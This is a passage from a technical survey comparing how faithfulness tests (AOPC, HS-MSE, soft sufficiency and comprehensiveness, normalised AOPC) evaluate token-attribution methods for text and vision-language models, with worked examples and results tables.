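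Among the remaining methods, simple averaging ties with the tensor method or beats it in every row. Even an average of raw attention weights comes close, with an AOPC of 0.141 on Pythia. On Phi, two averaging methods had a higher HS-MSE (0.934 and 0.905) than the best tensor score (0.892), which contradicts Atad and colleagues' statement that their method always came first or second. The table has no error bars, so we can't tell whether a gap such as 0.148 to 0.147 is meaningful.

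On Phi, Norm has the highest HS-MSE of the three tensor scores and the lowest AOPC, but the differences are at most 0.006, so it is hard to say whether HS-MSE and AOPC disagree about these methods. In the table, the two measures agree about a very large difference, which is a much easier test than ranking several good methods.

The researchers suggest that the results are unclear because a model trained to predict the next token relies mostly on nearby text. This would explain the ties, because if the last few tokens determine most of the final state, every method that ranks them near the top will do well, and the order of the rest will hardly matter. Masking the last token has an especially direct effect because it changes the input at the position where the test measures the hidden state.

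Nearby text might also explain why rollout does so badly. In these models each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so multiplying the matrices across layers tends to move weight towards the start of the text. A ranking that puts the most recent tokens first would test the whole explanation, but Atad and colleagues do not include one. If it scored as well as the tensor method, the table would show only that these methods favour recent tokens.

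### An attribution built from the measured state

In+Out has an advantage in an HS-MSE test because it uses the same vector that the test measures. Apart from constant terms, the contributions $c_j$ add up to the final state $h$, so the scores add up to its squared length:

$$\sum_j c_j \cdot h = h \cdot h = \lVert h \rVert^2$$

In the three-token example, In+Out gives scores of 9, 1.5 and 0.75, which add up to 11.25, the squared length of (1.5, 3). In+Class gives 0, 2 and 1, which add up to the logit of 3. In+Out ranks token 1 first and does better on HS-MSE (5.04 to 2.42), while In+Class ranks token 2 first and does better on AOPC (0.38 to 0.22). Both describe the model correctly, but they divide up different quantities, and each does best on the test that measures the quantity it divides.

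In+Out scores do not match HS-MSE perfectly. When tokens 1 and 4 cancel, In+Out gives both a score of zero, although removing either one alone produces an HS-MSE of 4.5. The test also reruns the real model with tokens masked, whereas the scores come from a frozen map of the unmasked run. In+Out's prediction of a high HS-MSE could therefore have been wrong.

The other results suggest that using the final state explains only part of In+Out's lead. Norm does not use the final state, and it still beat the baselines on all four classifiers, though by much less than In+Out. On Pythia, In+Out had the lowest HS-MSE of the three tensor scores, so building a score from the measured state does not guarantee the best result. Measuring the outputs of DeiT and BERT would show how much of In+Out's lead there concerns the models' decisions. The study reports AOPC only for the three text generators, where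 the tensor method has no lead over simple averaging.

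## Tests on generated text and on image-and-text models

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already generated. An experimenter testing an attribution on generated text therefore has to decide which tokens to score and whether to let the model generate a new answer after each removal. Models that also take images are harder to test, because image patches and words need different replacements but may have to share one ranking.

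### Scoring a written answer

The simplest choice is to score one token. Liu and colleagues record the log-probability of the correct next word, even where the model would have written something else. Other studies score what the model wrote. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, score the label word in classification tasks ("Positive" or "Negative") and every fifth token in longer texts. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, score the whole response, including the reasoning before the final answer.

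To score a whole response, the experimenter usually keeps the original text fixed. After each removal, the model does not write again. It receives the altered prompt $x$ together with the original answer $y$, and the experimenter records the probability it gives to each of the $n$ answer tokens in turn:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model wrote a new answer each time, the experimenter would also need a way to measure how similar two texts are.

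The probability of a whole answer shrinks with its length. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, $n$, before converting it back, which gives 0.9 in this example. But this average can change little even when the most important token becomes much less likely. Suppose a removal lowers the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.009 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average falls only to 0.86, although the total log-probability falls by 4.6, as much as it would for a one-token answer.

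Fixed text can also supply information that the test has removed. In one of Yuan's examples, the model's reasoning about a photograph of an officer includes the words "wearing" and "badge". If the test then blurs the officer's cap, those words can still help the model predict the rest of the answer. The score probably depends most on the tokens that first describe what is in the image.

Removing one token at a time takes many model runs when the prompt is long. Yuan and colleagues follow FlashTrace, an attribution method for reasoning models, and divide the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups of about equal size, so each curve needs at most 21 model runs. For an image of 176 patches, each group has eight or nine patches. In the example of the officer, a method that considers only direct influence ranks the cap 164th, and one that follows the strongest path through the reasoning ranks it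 51st. Yuan and colleagues' method combines all the paths and ranks it second. These ranks fall into the 19th, sixth and first groups, so the test can distinguish them.

### Averaging over every possible token

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the answer fixed but avoid choosing a replacement for the removed token. They score prompt token $p_\mu$ by comparing the probability of the answer $r$ with and without knowledge of that token:

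$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ without the value of } p_\mu)}$$

The denominator is an average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probability for each token at that position given the rest of the prompt.

Suppose only three words could fill the gap in "A dull plot but ___ acting": "brilliant" (probability 0.4), "decent" (0.4) and "awful" (0.2). If the model answers "positive" with probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.10 respectively, the weighted average is 0.68. The score for "brilliant" is log(0.95/0.68) = 0.33. If the review had said "awful", that word's score for the same answer would be −1.92. A negative score means that some other token in that place would make the answer more likely.

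The alternative tokens fit their context, as in tests that use counterfactual edits, but the calculation needs a sum over the whole vocabulary for each position. Removing two tokens together would require a sum over all pairs, so the method is impractical for a curve based on removing tokens cumulatively.

Shilpika and colleagues applied the score to seven prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They also replaced each prompt token with likely alternatives and let the models write new answers. Answers varied more when the replaced token had a score far from zero, which suggests that scores computed from a fixed answer give some information about what the model would write freely. The evidence is limited because there were few prompts and any change of wording counted as a different answer.

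In one case the score led to a better prompt. Llama-3.2 1B gave a muddled answer to a question about the Cassini space probe, and part of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score. Guided by the model's top alternative, the researchers replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", and the model then gave a clearer answer with the correct year.

### Jacobian Scopes on next-word prediction

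Liu's group tests three attribution methods called Jacobian Scopes. Each starts from the Jacobian $J_t$, a matrix that describes how a small change in the vector of token $t$ would move the final hidden state. The score is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

where $v$ is the direction of interest. Semantic Scope uses the readout vector of the target word. Temperature Scope uses the direction of the hidden state itself, which tracks changes in its length and so in the model's confidence. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement would change the whole next-token distribution most. Only Semantic Scope needs to know the target word.

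The tests ran six models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA and 1,000 from a German-to-English translation set. The table shows AOPC for two of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. A more negative AOPC is better.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.71 | −1.34 |
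| Input × Gradient | −1.72 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.68 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.86 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.77 | −1.20 |

The best Scope was significantly better than the best existing method in ten of the twelve combinations and significantly worse only for Gemma-3 4B on translation. All the methods in the table were far better than a random order.

Fisher and Temperature Scope usually did better than Semantic Scope, which is surprising because the test measures the probability of one particular word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also those on which its likely predictions depend. Another possible explanation is that Semantic Scope follows the target's logit, whereas the log-probability also depends on the logits of all competing words. A prompt token that lowers a competitor's logit can therefore affect the test result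 without affecting the target's logit. An attribution based on the gradient of the log-probability would help to decide between these explanations.

### Soft perturbation

The tests so far either remove a token completely or leave it intact, so tokens with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 are treated the same if both are in the top 10%. Zhao and Aletras designed two measures, soft normalised sufficiency (Soft-NS) and soft normalised comprehensiveness (Soft-NC), that use the scores themselves.

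Soft-NS and Soft-NC both require scores between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, the experimenter keeps each number in a token's vector with a probability equal to the token's score and sets the rest to zero. In BERT-base, a token with a score of 0.75 keeps about 576 of its 768 numbers. For Soft-NC, the probability of keeping a number is one minus the score, so the highest-scoring tokens have the most numbers set to zero.

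The experimenter then compares the resulting drop in the predicted class's probability with $d_0$, the drop when the whole input is zero. If $d_{\text{keep}}$ and $d_{\text{remove}}$ are the drops in the two versions, and neither is negative, the formulas simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{keep}}}{d_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{d_0}$$

Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the intact review and 0.50 for the zeroed one, so $d_0$ is 0.40. If the Soft-NS version of the input gives 0.80, Soft-NS is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75. If the Soft-NC version gives 0.70, Soft-NC is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

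Zhao and Aletras checked the measures by counting how often each one gave a real attribution a better score than a random one for the same text. Across four classification datasets and five attribution methods, Soft-NC did so in 52.9% of comparisons and its ordinary counterpart in 39.4%. For sufficiency, the soft version did so in 46.2% and the ordinary version in 34.9%. The soft versions are clearly better, but choosing at random would be right half the time. Ties may explain some of the low rates, because the formulas set negative drops to zero, which can produce ties, and a tie does not count as a success.

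Huang and Chan use a version for generated text that differs in two ways. It measures the change in the whole next-token distribution with the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \left[\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2\right]^{1/2}$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Like hidden-state distance, this needs no target word. Their version also keeps or zeroes each token's entire vector. Any single run is then an ordinary removal of a random set of tokens, and the perturbation is gradual only in the average over 15 runs. This gives up part of the original idea, which was to avoid removing whole tokens.

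### Correcting for the number of words kept

A method with higher scores on average keeps more of the text in the Soft-NS test, and removes more of it in the Soft-NC test. This can improve both results without a better ranking. In this invented example, two attributions rank the words of the review identically:

| Word | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| acting | 0.25 | 0.50 |
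| but | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| plot | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| a | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| dull | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Expected number of words kept | 1.34 | 2.40 |

Huang and Chan found much larger differences when they applied the uncorrected measures to IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1 8B. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
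| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on Soft-NS, which is strong evidence that the measure gives higher values when more words are kept. The Soft-NC results are less clear, because random scores removed the most words but did no better than Integrated Gradients. The number of words removed therefore cannot fully explain the Soft-NC results.

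Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average score equals a target share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve. In the example, a target of 40% leaves B unchanged and gives A an $\alpha$ of 0.5. The square roots of A's scores equal B's scores, so the two attributions now get the same result.

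Huang and Chan say that a good result requires scores that are well-calibrated probabilities of importance, but squaring all the scores does not change the result. The corrected measure therefore does not detect whether an attribution exaggerates or understates the differences between tokens in this way. A score of exactly zero also stays zero at any positive power, so an attribution with many zeros cannot reach a high target share unless the experimenter first adjusts it.

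The correction changed the rankings considerably. On IMDb, random scores came last on the corrected Soft-NS for both Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Value Zeroing rose from last place to first on one model and second on the other. Grad-ELLM dropped from first place to fifth and third.

The corrected Soft-NC is still poor at identifying random scores. When its results are averaged over five datasets, random scores beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. In ordinary deletion and insertion tests on three of the datasets, random scores came last in three of the four averages and second to last in the fourth. Huang and Chan also report that real methods outperform random scores only when the target share is above about half. They could not tell whether this is because the models need more context or because the methods misrank the most important tokens.

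Grad-ELLM had the best average corrected Soft-NC for both models, but this is weak evidence that it is better. It led by 0.520 to 0.517 on one model and by 0.919 to 0.887 on the other. The larger lead depends on BoolQ, where every method scored above 1.5. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM would rank fourth. A score above 1 means that removing words according to their attribution scores changed the predictions more than zeroing the whole input did, which is hard to interpret as lost evidence. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage because Huang and Chan chose how many layers it should use for each model and dataset by comparing results on the same measures.

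A further test kept the attention weights from the intact run, so removing a token changed only the content it passed on. Grad-ELLM then ranked first on Soft-NC for one model and seventh of nine for the other. The ranking of attribution methods can therefore depend on whether the attention weights can change when a token is removed.

### HETA's results

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses the soft measures without this correction. HETA scores a token by combining three quantities: how much flows from it to the target position through attention, how sharply the target's log-probability curves around the token's vector, and how much the predicted distribution changes when the token is masked. The main tests cover three datasets and three models, with 6, 14 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives some of the Soft-NC results for LongRA, which inserts distracting sentences between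 related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo".

| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Peering, a hidden-state matching method | 2.05 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 0.13 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 1.55 |

HETA had the highest score on both soft measures in every combination, but a fivefold lead is hard to interpret. Soft-NS scores range from −0.22 to 2.60, while Huang and Chan's formula can only give values between 0 and 1. A Soft-NC of 10.3 would also be strange under that formula, because the Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, so zeroing the entire prompt would have to move the predictions by less than 0.1. HETA's results must therefore use a different formula or scale. They also don't include random scores or the share of words each method kept, so part of the lead may come from higher average attribution scores. HETA also has an advantage because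 it masks tokens to calculate its own attribution scores.

The paper adds a test that removes nothing from the input. It joins a story passage to a passage that answers a science question, then subtracts the story's attribution from that of the relevant words in the science passage. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, and ReAGent between 3.35 and 3.78. These scores also need an explanation, because the attributions are supposed to add up to one and HETA's are never negative, so the difference should lie between −1 and 1.

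### Reasoning about images

Yuan and colleagues test attributions for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reason in words before answering. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers once, always choosing the most likely next token, in up to 2,048 tokens. The researchers keep this text fixed, whether or not the answer is correct.
2. They rank tokens by the absolute size of their scores. The image-only setting ranks the patches alone, and the joint setting ranks patches and question tokens together. Formatting tokens are exempt.
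3. They divide the ranking into at most 20 groups.
4. For deletion, they blur the image regions that belong to the selected patches and replace question tokens with padding. For insertion, they start with everything blurred or padded and restore the groups in the same order.
5. They record the average probability of the fixed response, rescale it from 0 for the fully altered input to 1 for the intact one, and make each curve move in only one direction.

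The last step replaces each point on a deletion curve with the lowest value reached so far, and each point on an insertion curve with the highest. For example, a deletion curve of 1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0 becomes 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0, and the area under it falls from 0.46 to 0.38. The adjustment never worsens a score, and it helps most when the curve is uneven, because a removal that disrupts the model briefly then counts as though the effect had lasted.

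VTRACE's developers tested it against seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks. These results are for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar, whose questions require looking at the image.

| Method | Image-only insertion (higher is better) | Image-only deletion (lower is better) | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
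| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| HETA | 0.497 | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.245 |
| ReAGent | 0.505 | 0.458 | 0.371 | 0.325 |

Across the six benchmarks, VTRACE improved joint insertion by 7.1% and joint deletion by 18.0% over the best existing methods. It also led on a smaller Qwen model and on InternVL3.5-8B. The joint results were about as good for wrong answers as for correct ones, which is expected if the attribution shows what the model used rather than what it should have used.

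The table doesn't include a random order as a baseline. The gap between a method's insertion and deletion scores is only a rough substitute, because forcing the curves to move in one direction widens that gap even for a random order. ReAGent's insertion score is only about 0.05 higher than its deletion score in either setting, so it may be little better than random. A random baseline would settle this and would be easy to add.

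VTRACE estimates how much the response depends on the image and on the question by replacing each with padding, then scales the two sets of scores to match. This estimate resembles the test, since both measure how much the probability of the response falls, but the scaling accounts for little of VTRACE's lead. Without it, joint insertion falls from 0.610 to 0.602 on average, and joint deletion worsens from 0.187 to 0.200. Leaving out the paths through the reasoning lowers insertion far more, to 0.470.

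Yuan and colleagues argue that existing methods rank images too low. In one of their examples, image patches made up about a quarter of VTRACE's top 10% of tokens and almost none of the other methods'. The joint scores support this view, but they also depend on how tokens are replaced. Padding removes a word completely, while blurring a patch leaves its colours and rough shapes. A stronger blur would make patches look more important relative to words and could change which mix of tokens scores best.

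### Scanned documents

Saifullah and colleagues also rank different kinds of input together. Their models label whole documents, label individual words, or find the answer to a question on a page. BERT and RoBERTa use only the text and word order, LiLT adds the page layout, and LayoutLMv3 also uses the image. The researchers combine attribution scores for whole words and image patches, adjust for their size, and remove 1% of these units at a time until none remain. Their evaluation metrics include AOPC relative to a random order and the area between perturbation curves (normally MoRF and LeRF).

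To choose replacements, the researchers randomly replaced between 10% and 80% of the units and selected the option that harmed performance least for each kind of input. For LayoutLMv3, the least harmful options were the mask token for text, zeros for word positions and the average image for patches. They reason that every option removes information, so extra harm probably comes from unfamiliar input. That is plausible, but an option may also do less harm because it removes less information, a known risk with the mask token.

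Occlusion, raw attention, Feature Ablation (which replaces one unit at a time) and Integrated Gradients had the best average ranks for faithfulness. Simpler gradient methods did worst, although many of the differences were not statistically significant.

Raw attention and Integrated Gradients are both among the four best methods overall, but they gave opposite results when LayoutLMv3 classified documents from RVL-CDIP. Up to 80% of the units that raw attention ranked in the top tenth were image patches, whereas Integrated Gradients gave most weight to the text. A good average rank therefore does not settle whether this model relies mainly on words or on images.

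Tests that remove units in ranked order become slow when a model makes many predictions about one input, because each prediction has its own ranking. In the word-labelling tasks, one such measure took about 2.3 seconds per prediction, compared with 10 to 13 milliseconds for measures that use random removals, which can share model runs. At that rate, testing one attribution method on a form with 179 labelled words would take about seven minutes. Generated text has the same problem if each output token has its own attribution.

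### Findings that hold across protocols

The main studies in this section differ in nearly every part of the test.

| Study | What it measures | How it removes tokens | Amount removed | Random control reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Log-probability of the correct next word | Zeros | 5%, 10% and 20% | Yes |
| Huang and Chan | Change in the next-token distribution | Zeros, at random according to score | Target shares from 5% to 95% | Yes |
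| Yuan and colleagues | Average probability of the whole response | Blur and padding | Everything, in up to 20 groups | No |
| Saifullah and colleagues | Probability of a predicted class, label or answer position | A separate replacement for each kind of input | Everything, in steps of 1% | Yes |

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* tests its attribution method, MACS, by blocking attention, which may not give the same ranking as using zeros or padding.

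Raw attention does well under several of these protocols. It was among the best methods on documents, came first in Huang and Chan's ordinary deletion test on Mistral, and came first on corrected Soft-NS and second on corrected Soft-NC with Llama-3.1 70B. In the TensorLens tests on text generators, simple averages of attention weights came close to the best methods. Because these studies remove tokens in different ways and measure different quantities, their agreement is reasonable evidence that attention weights identify many of the tokens that matter. On BoolQ, however, gradient methods did better than attention in the deletion tests on both Llama and Mistral.

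Methods that calculate their scores by altering the input do not always do well in removal tests. Occlusion and Feature Ablation did well on documents, and Value Zeroing came first in Huang and Chan's ordinary deletion test on Llama. ReAGent, which substitutes plausible words, ranked near the bottom in the studies by Huang and Chan and by Yuan and colleagues, where the tests used zeros, blur or padding instead. This difference in replacements may explain ReAGent's low rank, although Huang and Chan also reduced the number of steps it could use, to save time.

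HETA came first by a wide margin in its own tests on text, but had the worst image-only scores of the eight methods on MMStar. The models, inputs and tests all differ, so we can't tell which of them caused the change. Even studies whose measures have similar names can disagree. On TellMeWhy, a set of questions about stories, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports a Soft-NC of 1.28 for ReAGent and 0.13 for Integrated Gradients with Llama-3.1 70B. With Huang and Chan's corrected measure, the two methods score almost the same on one of their smaller models, and Integrated Gradients is clearly ahead on the other. Finding out whether the formula or the model is responsible would require scoring the same attributions of the same answers with both versions of the measure.

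## Why scores cannot be compared across models without normalisation

An attribution method can get a higher AOPC on one model than on another even if it describes both perfectly. AOPC depends partly on how many tokens a model uses and how it combines them. Edin and colleagues show that these properties limit how high or low AOPC can be for any ranking of the tokens, and that the limits differ between models and inputs. This is why the earlier comparison of Mamba with a transformer was hard to interpret. HS-MSE has the further problem that its scale is arbitrary.

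Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compared raw AOPC across models. Some tested whether a training technique, such as adversarial training, makes a model's explanations more faithful. Others compared self-explaining architectures or evaluated explanations on unfamiliar data. In any of these studies, a higher score could have come from the model rather than from better attributions.

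### Four small models with different limits

Four example models each take four inputs, all equal to 1. Each model outputs 1.0 when all the inputs are present and 0 when all are removed, so the models differ only in their outputs when some but not all of the inputs are removed.

The first model is the linear one from the discussion of AOPC, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and lower and upper AOPC limits of 0.50 and 0.75. The second model is also linear, with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Removing its inputs from the largest weight to the smallest gives an AOPC of (4 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.90, and the reverse order gives 0.35.

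With the correct attribution, the second model therefore scores better on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but only because it relies mostly on one input. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few inputs may be a good property, but think researchers should measure it separately, using entropy (here, how evenly importance is spread over the inputs).

The other two models combine their inputs in pairs:

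$$f_{\text{OR}} = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_{\text{AND}} = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

An OR term equals 1 if at least one of its two inputs is present, and an AND term equals 1 only if both are.

In the OR model, the first removal never changes the output, because the other input in the pair is still there. The second removal lowers the output, by 0.7 or 0.3, only if it removes the other input from the same pair. After three removals exactly one pair is gone, and after four the output has dropped by 1.0. Removing the stronger pair first gives the highest AOPC, while removing one input from each pair and then the rest of the weaker pair gives the lowest.

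In the AND model, the first removal breaks a pair and causes a drop of 0.7 or 0.3. The second either breaks the other pair, for a total drop of 1.0, or removes the remaining input of the broken pair and changes nothing. After three removals, both pairs are broken.

| Limit | Removal order | Drops after each removal | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, highest | $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 2.4 / 4 = 0.600 |
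| OR, lowest | $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 1.3 / 4 = 0.325 |
| AND, highest | $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.7 / 4 = 0.925 |
| AND, lowest | $x_3, x_4, x_1, x_2$ | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.6 / 4 = 0.650 |

A score of 0.60 is therefore the best possible for the OR model but lower than the worst possible for the AND model.

Edin and colleagues suspect that other faithfulness scores have similar problems. One is the share of tokens removed before the prediction flips. If the two linear models switch class when their output falls below 0.5, removing inputs in the correct order flips the first model's prediction after two inputs and the second's after one. Another score, sensitivity-n, requires the attributions of a group of tokens to add up to the drop in output from removing that group. For the model $x_1 \lor x_2$, removing either input alone changes nothing, so each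 attribution must be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the attributions must also add up to 1, and no attributions can satisfy both conditions.

### Normalised AOPC

Normalised AOPC (NAOPC) measures where a score falls between the two limits for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

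The paper's algorithm uses this form. The printed equation instead subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0. With the correct form, the best possible comprehensiveness is 1 and the best possible sufficiency is 0.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | A raw score of 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
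| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 | Not reachable |

In the first linear model, a ranking that puts the most important input last ($x_2, x_1, x_3, x_4$) can still score 0.60, so the raw score does not show how poor the ranking is.

### Searching for the limits

The exact method tries every possible removal order. A text of $N$ tokens has $N!$ orders, or about 479 million for 12 tokens. Storing the model's outputs avoids most of this work, because each output depends only on which tokens are missing, and 12 tokens have only 4,096 combinations. But 100 tokens have about $10^{30}$ combinations, so the exact limits cannot feasibly be computed for most texts.

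For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search. To find the highest AOPC, the search extends each partial order by every remaining token at each step and keeps the $B$ orders with the largest total drops so far. A second search finds the lowest AOPC by keeping the orders with the smallest drops. The two searches take roughly $B \times N^2$ model runs, compared with $N$ for an ordinary AOPC.

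A narrow beam can miss the best order when tokens matter only in combination. In the OR model, every first removal gives a drop of zero, so a search with $B = 1$ may start with $x_3$ instead of $x_1$. It then removes $x_4$ and ends with a highest AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A ranking with an AOPC of 0.60 would then get a normalised score of about 3.7. Beam search can only make the range between the limits too narrow, so a normalised score above 1 or below 0 is a sign that the beam is too small.

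To choose $B$, the researchers start at 1 and double it until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. A beam of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG-News, which contains short news items sorted by topic, needed 1,000. They suggest that classifying these items depends on groups of words that the search must remove together, as in the OR example, but they have not tested this. The open-source Python package *Aopc*, available on PyPI, calculates exact and approximate limits and suggests a beam size.

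With a beam size of $B = 5$ and a BERT model of 110 million parameters, a 100-word text took about a minute on an A100 GPU. A 512-token text took about ten minutes, so 1,000 such texts would take a week. AG-News items are short, with a median of 37 words, but a beam size of 1,000 requires about 1.4 million model runs for an item of that length. Edin and colleagues consider larger models feasible because running time grows in proportion to model size. At that rate, however, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 12 hours for one 512-token text, which is too slow for most evaluations.

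The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so an experimenter can calculate them once for each model and text and reuse them for every method. A different replacement value changes the outputs, so it would require a new search.

### Results for twelve text classifiers

The experiments used twelve public models based on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The data came from AG-News, three sets of reviews (Yelp, IMDb and SST-2) and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by their logical relation. The eight attribution methods included attention, Integrated Gradients, LIME, occlusion and DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through all the components of a transformer. Tokens were removed by replacing them with the mask token, or with the end-of-text token for GPT-2, which has no mask token.

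The first experiment calculated exact AOPC limits for six sentiment classifiers on 339 Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The highest reachable AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first model but less than a third of the maximum for the second. The two models differ in architecture and training data, so this comparison does not show which caused the gap. Each model's limits also varied from review to review.

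The second experiment compared rankings before and after normalisation. The table gives Kendall correlations, which compare two rankings pair by pair. A value of 1 means the rankings order every pair the same way, and 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
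|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods. The largest changes were in comprehensiveness on AG-News and in sufficiency on the review datasets. The exceptions were sufficiency on SNLI, where the ranking of methods changed more, and comprehensiveness on SST-2, where there was almost no difference, although Edin and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across all datasets. The SNLI and AG-News results each come from only three models. With three models, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33, so the AG-News correlation of 0.25 reflects a smaller reordering than it seems to.

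These results are good evidence that raw AOPC can rank models misleadingly. They cast doubt on the eleven earlier studies but do not refute them, because the experiments did not repeat those studies with normalised scores.

### When normalisation changes the ranking of methods

Normalisation cannot change the ranking of attribution methods on a single input, because it subtracts one number from every method's score and divides by another, and neither number depends on the method. Shanklin and colleagues use the same reasoning to treat two versions of a faithfulness measure as equivalent if they differ by a shift and a positive rescaling that are the same for every explanation, since these preserve the ranking.

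Normalisation can change averages over many inputs because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. For example, a text with limits of 0.10 and 0.20 gets more weight than one with limits of 0.20 and 0.80.

| | Text 1, raw | Text 2, raw | Raw average | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.75 |
| Method B | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.355 | 0.55 |

Method B is slightly ahead on raw scores, but Method A is well ahead after normalisation because A found the best possible order for the first text. Whether normalisation improves the comparison depends on the text. If a text's range of possible scores is narrow because the order of removal hardly matters, normalisation can turn tiny differences into large ones. A text of one token has only one possible order, so its normalised score is undefined.

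Edin and colleagues recommend normalising whenever a study interprets a single score or compares models, even models that differ only in their random seed. They consider it unnecessary for ranking methods on one model and dataset, though they note that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. Huang and Chan's correction for the number of words kept does not remove differences between models.

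### Long texts with many irrelevant tokens

Normalisation had a larger effect on short texts than on long ones. Edin and colleagues suggest that this is because models use only a few of the tokens in a long text. Giving each of the four small models 96 extra tokens that it ignores would illustrate this.

| Model | Limits with 4 tokens | Limits with 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50–0.75 | 0.020–0.990 |
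| Second linear model | 0.35–0.90 | 0.014–0.996 |
| OR | 0.325–0.60 | 0.013–0.984 |
| AND | 0.65–0.925 | 0.026–0.997 |

A good ranking puts the four relevant tokens first for removal, and once they are gone the output stays at zero for almost the whole test. All four ranges become nearly 0 to 1, so dividing by their widths changes little.

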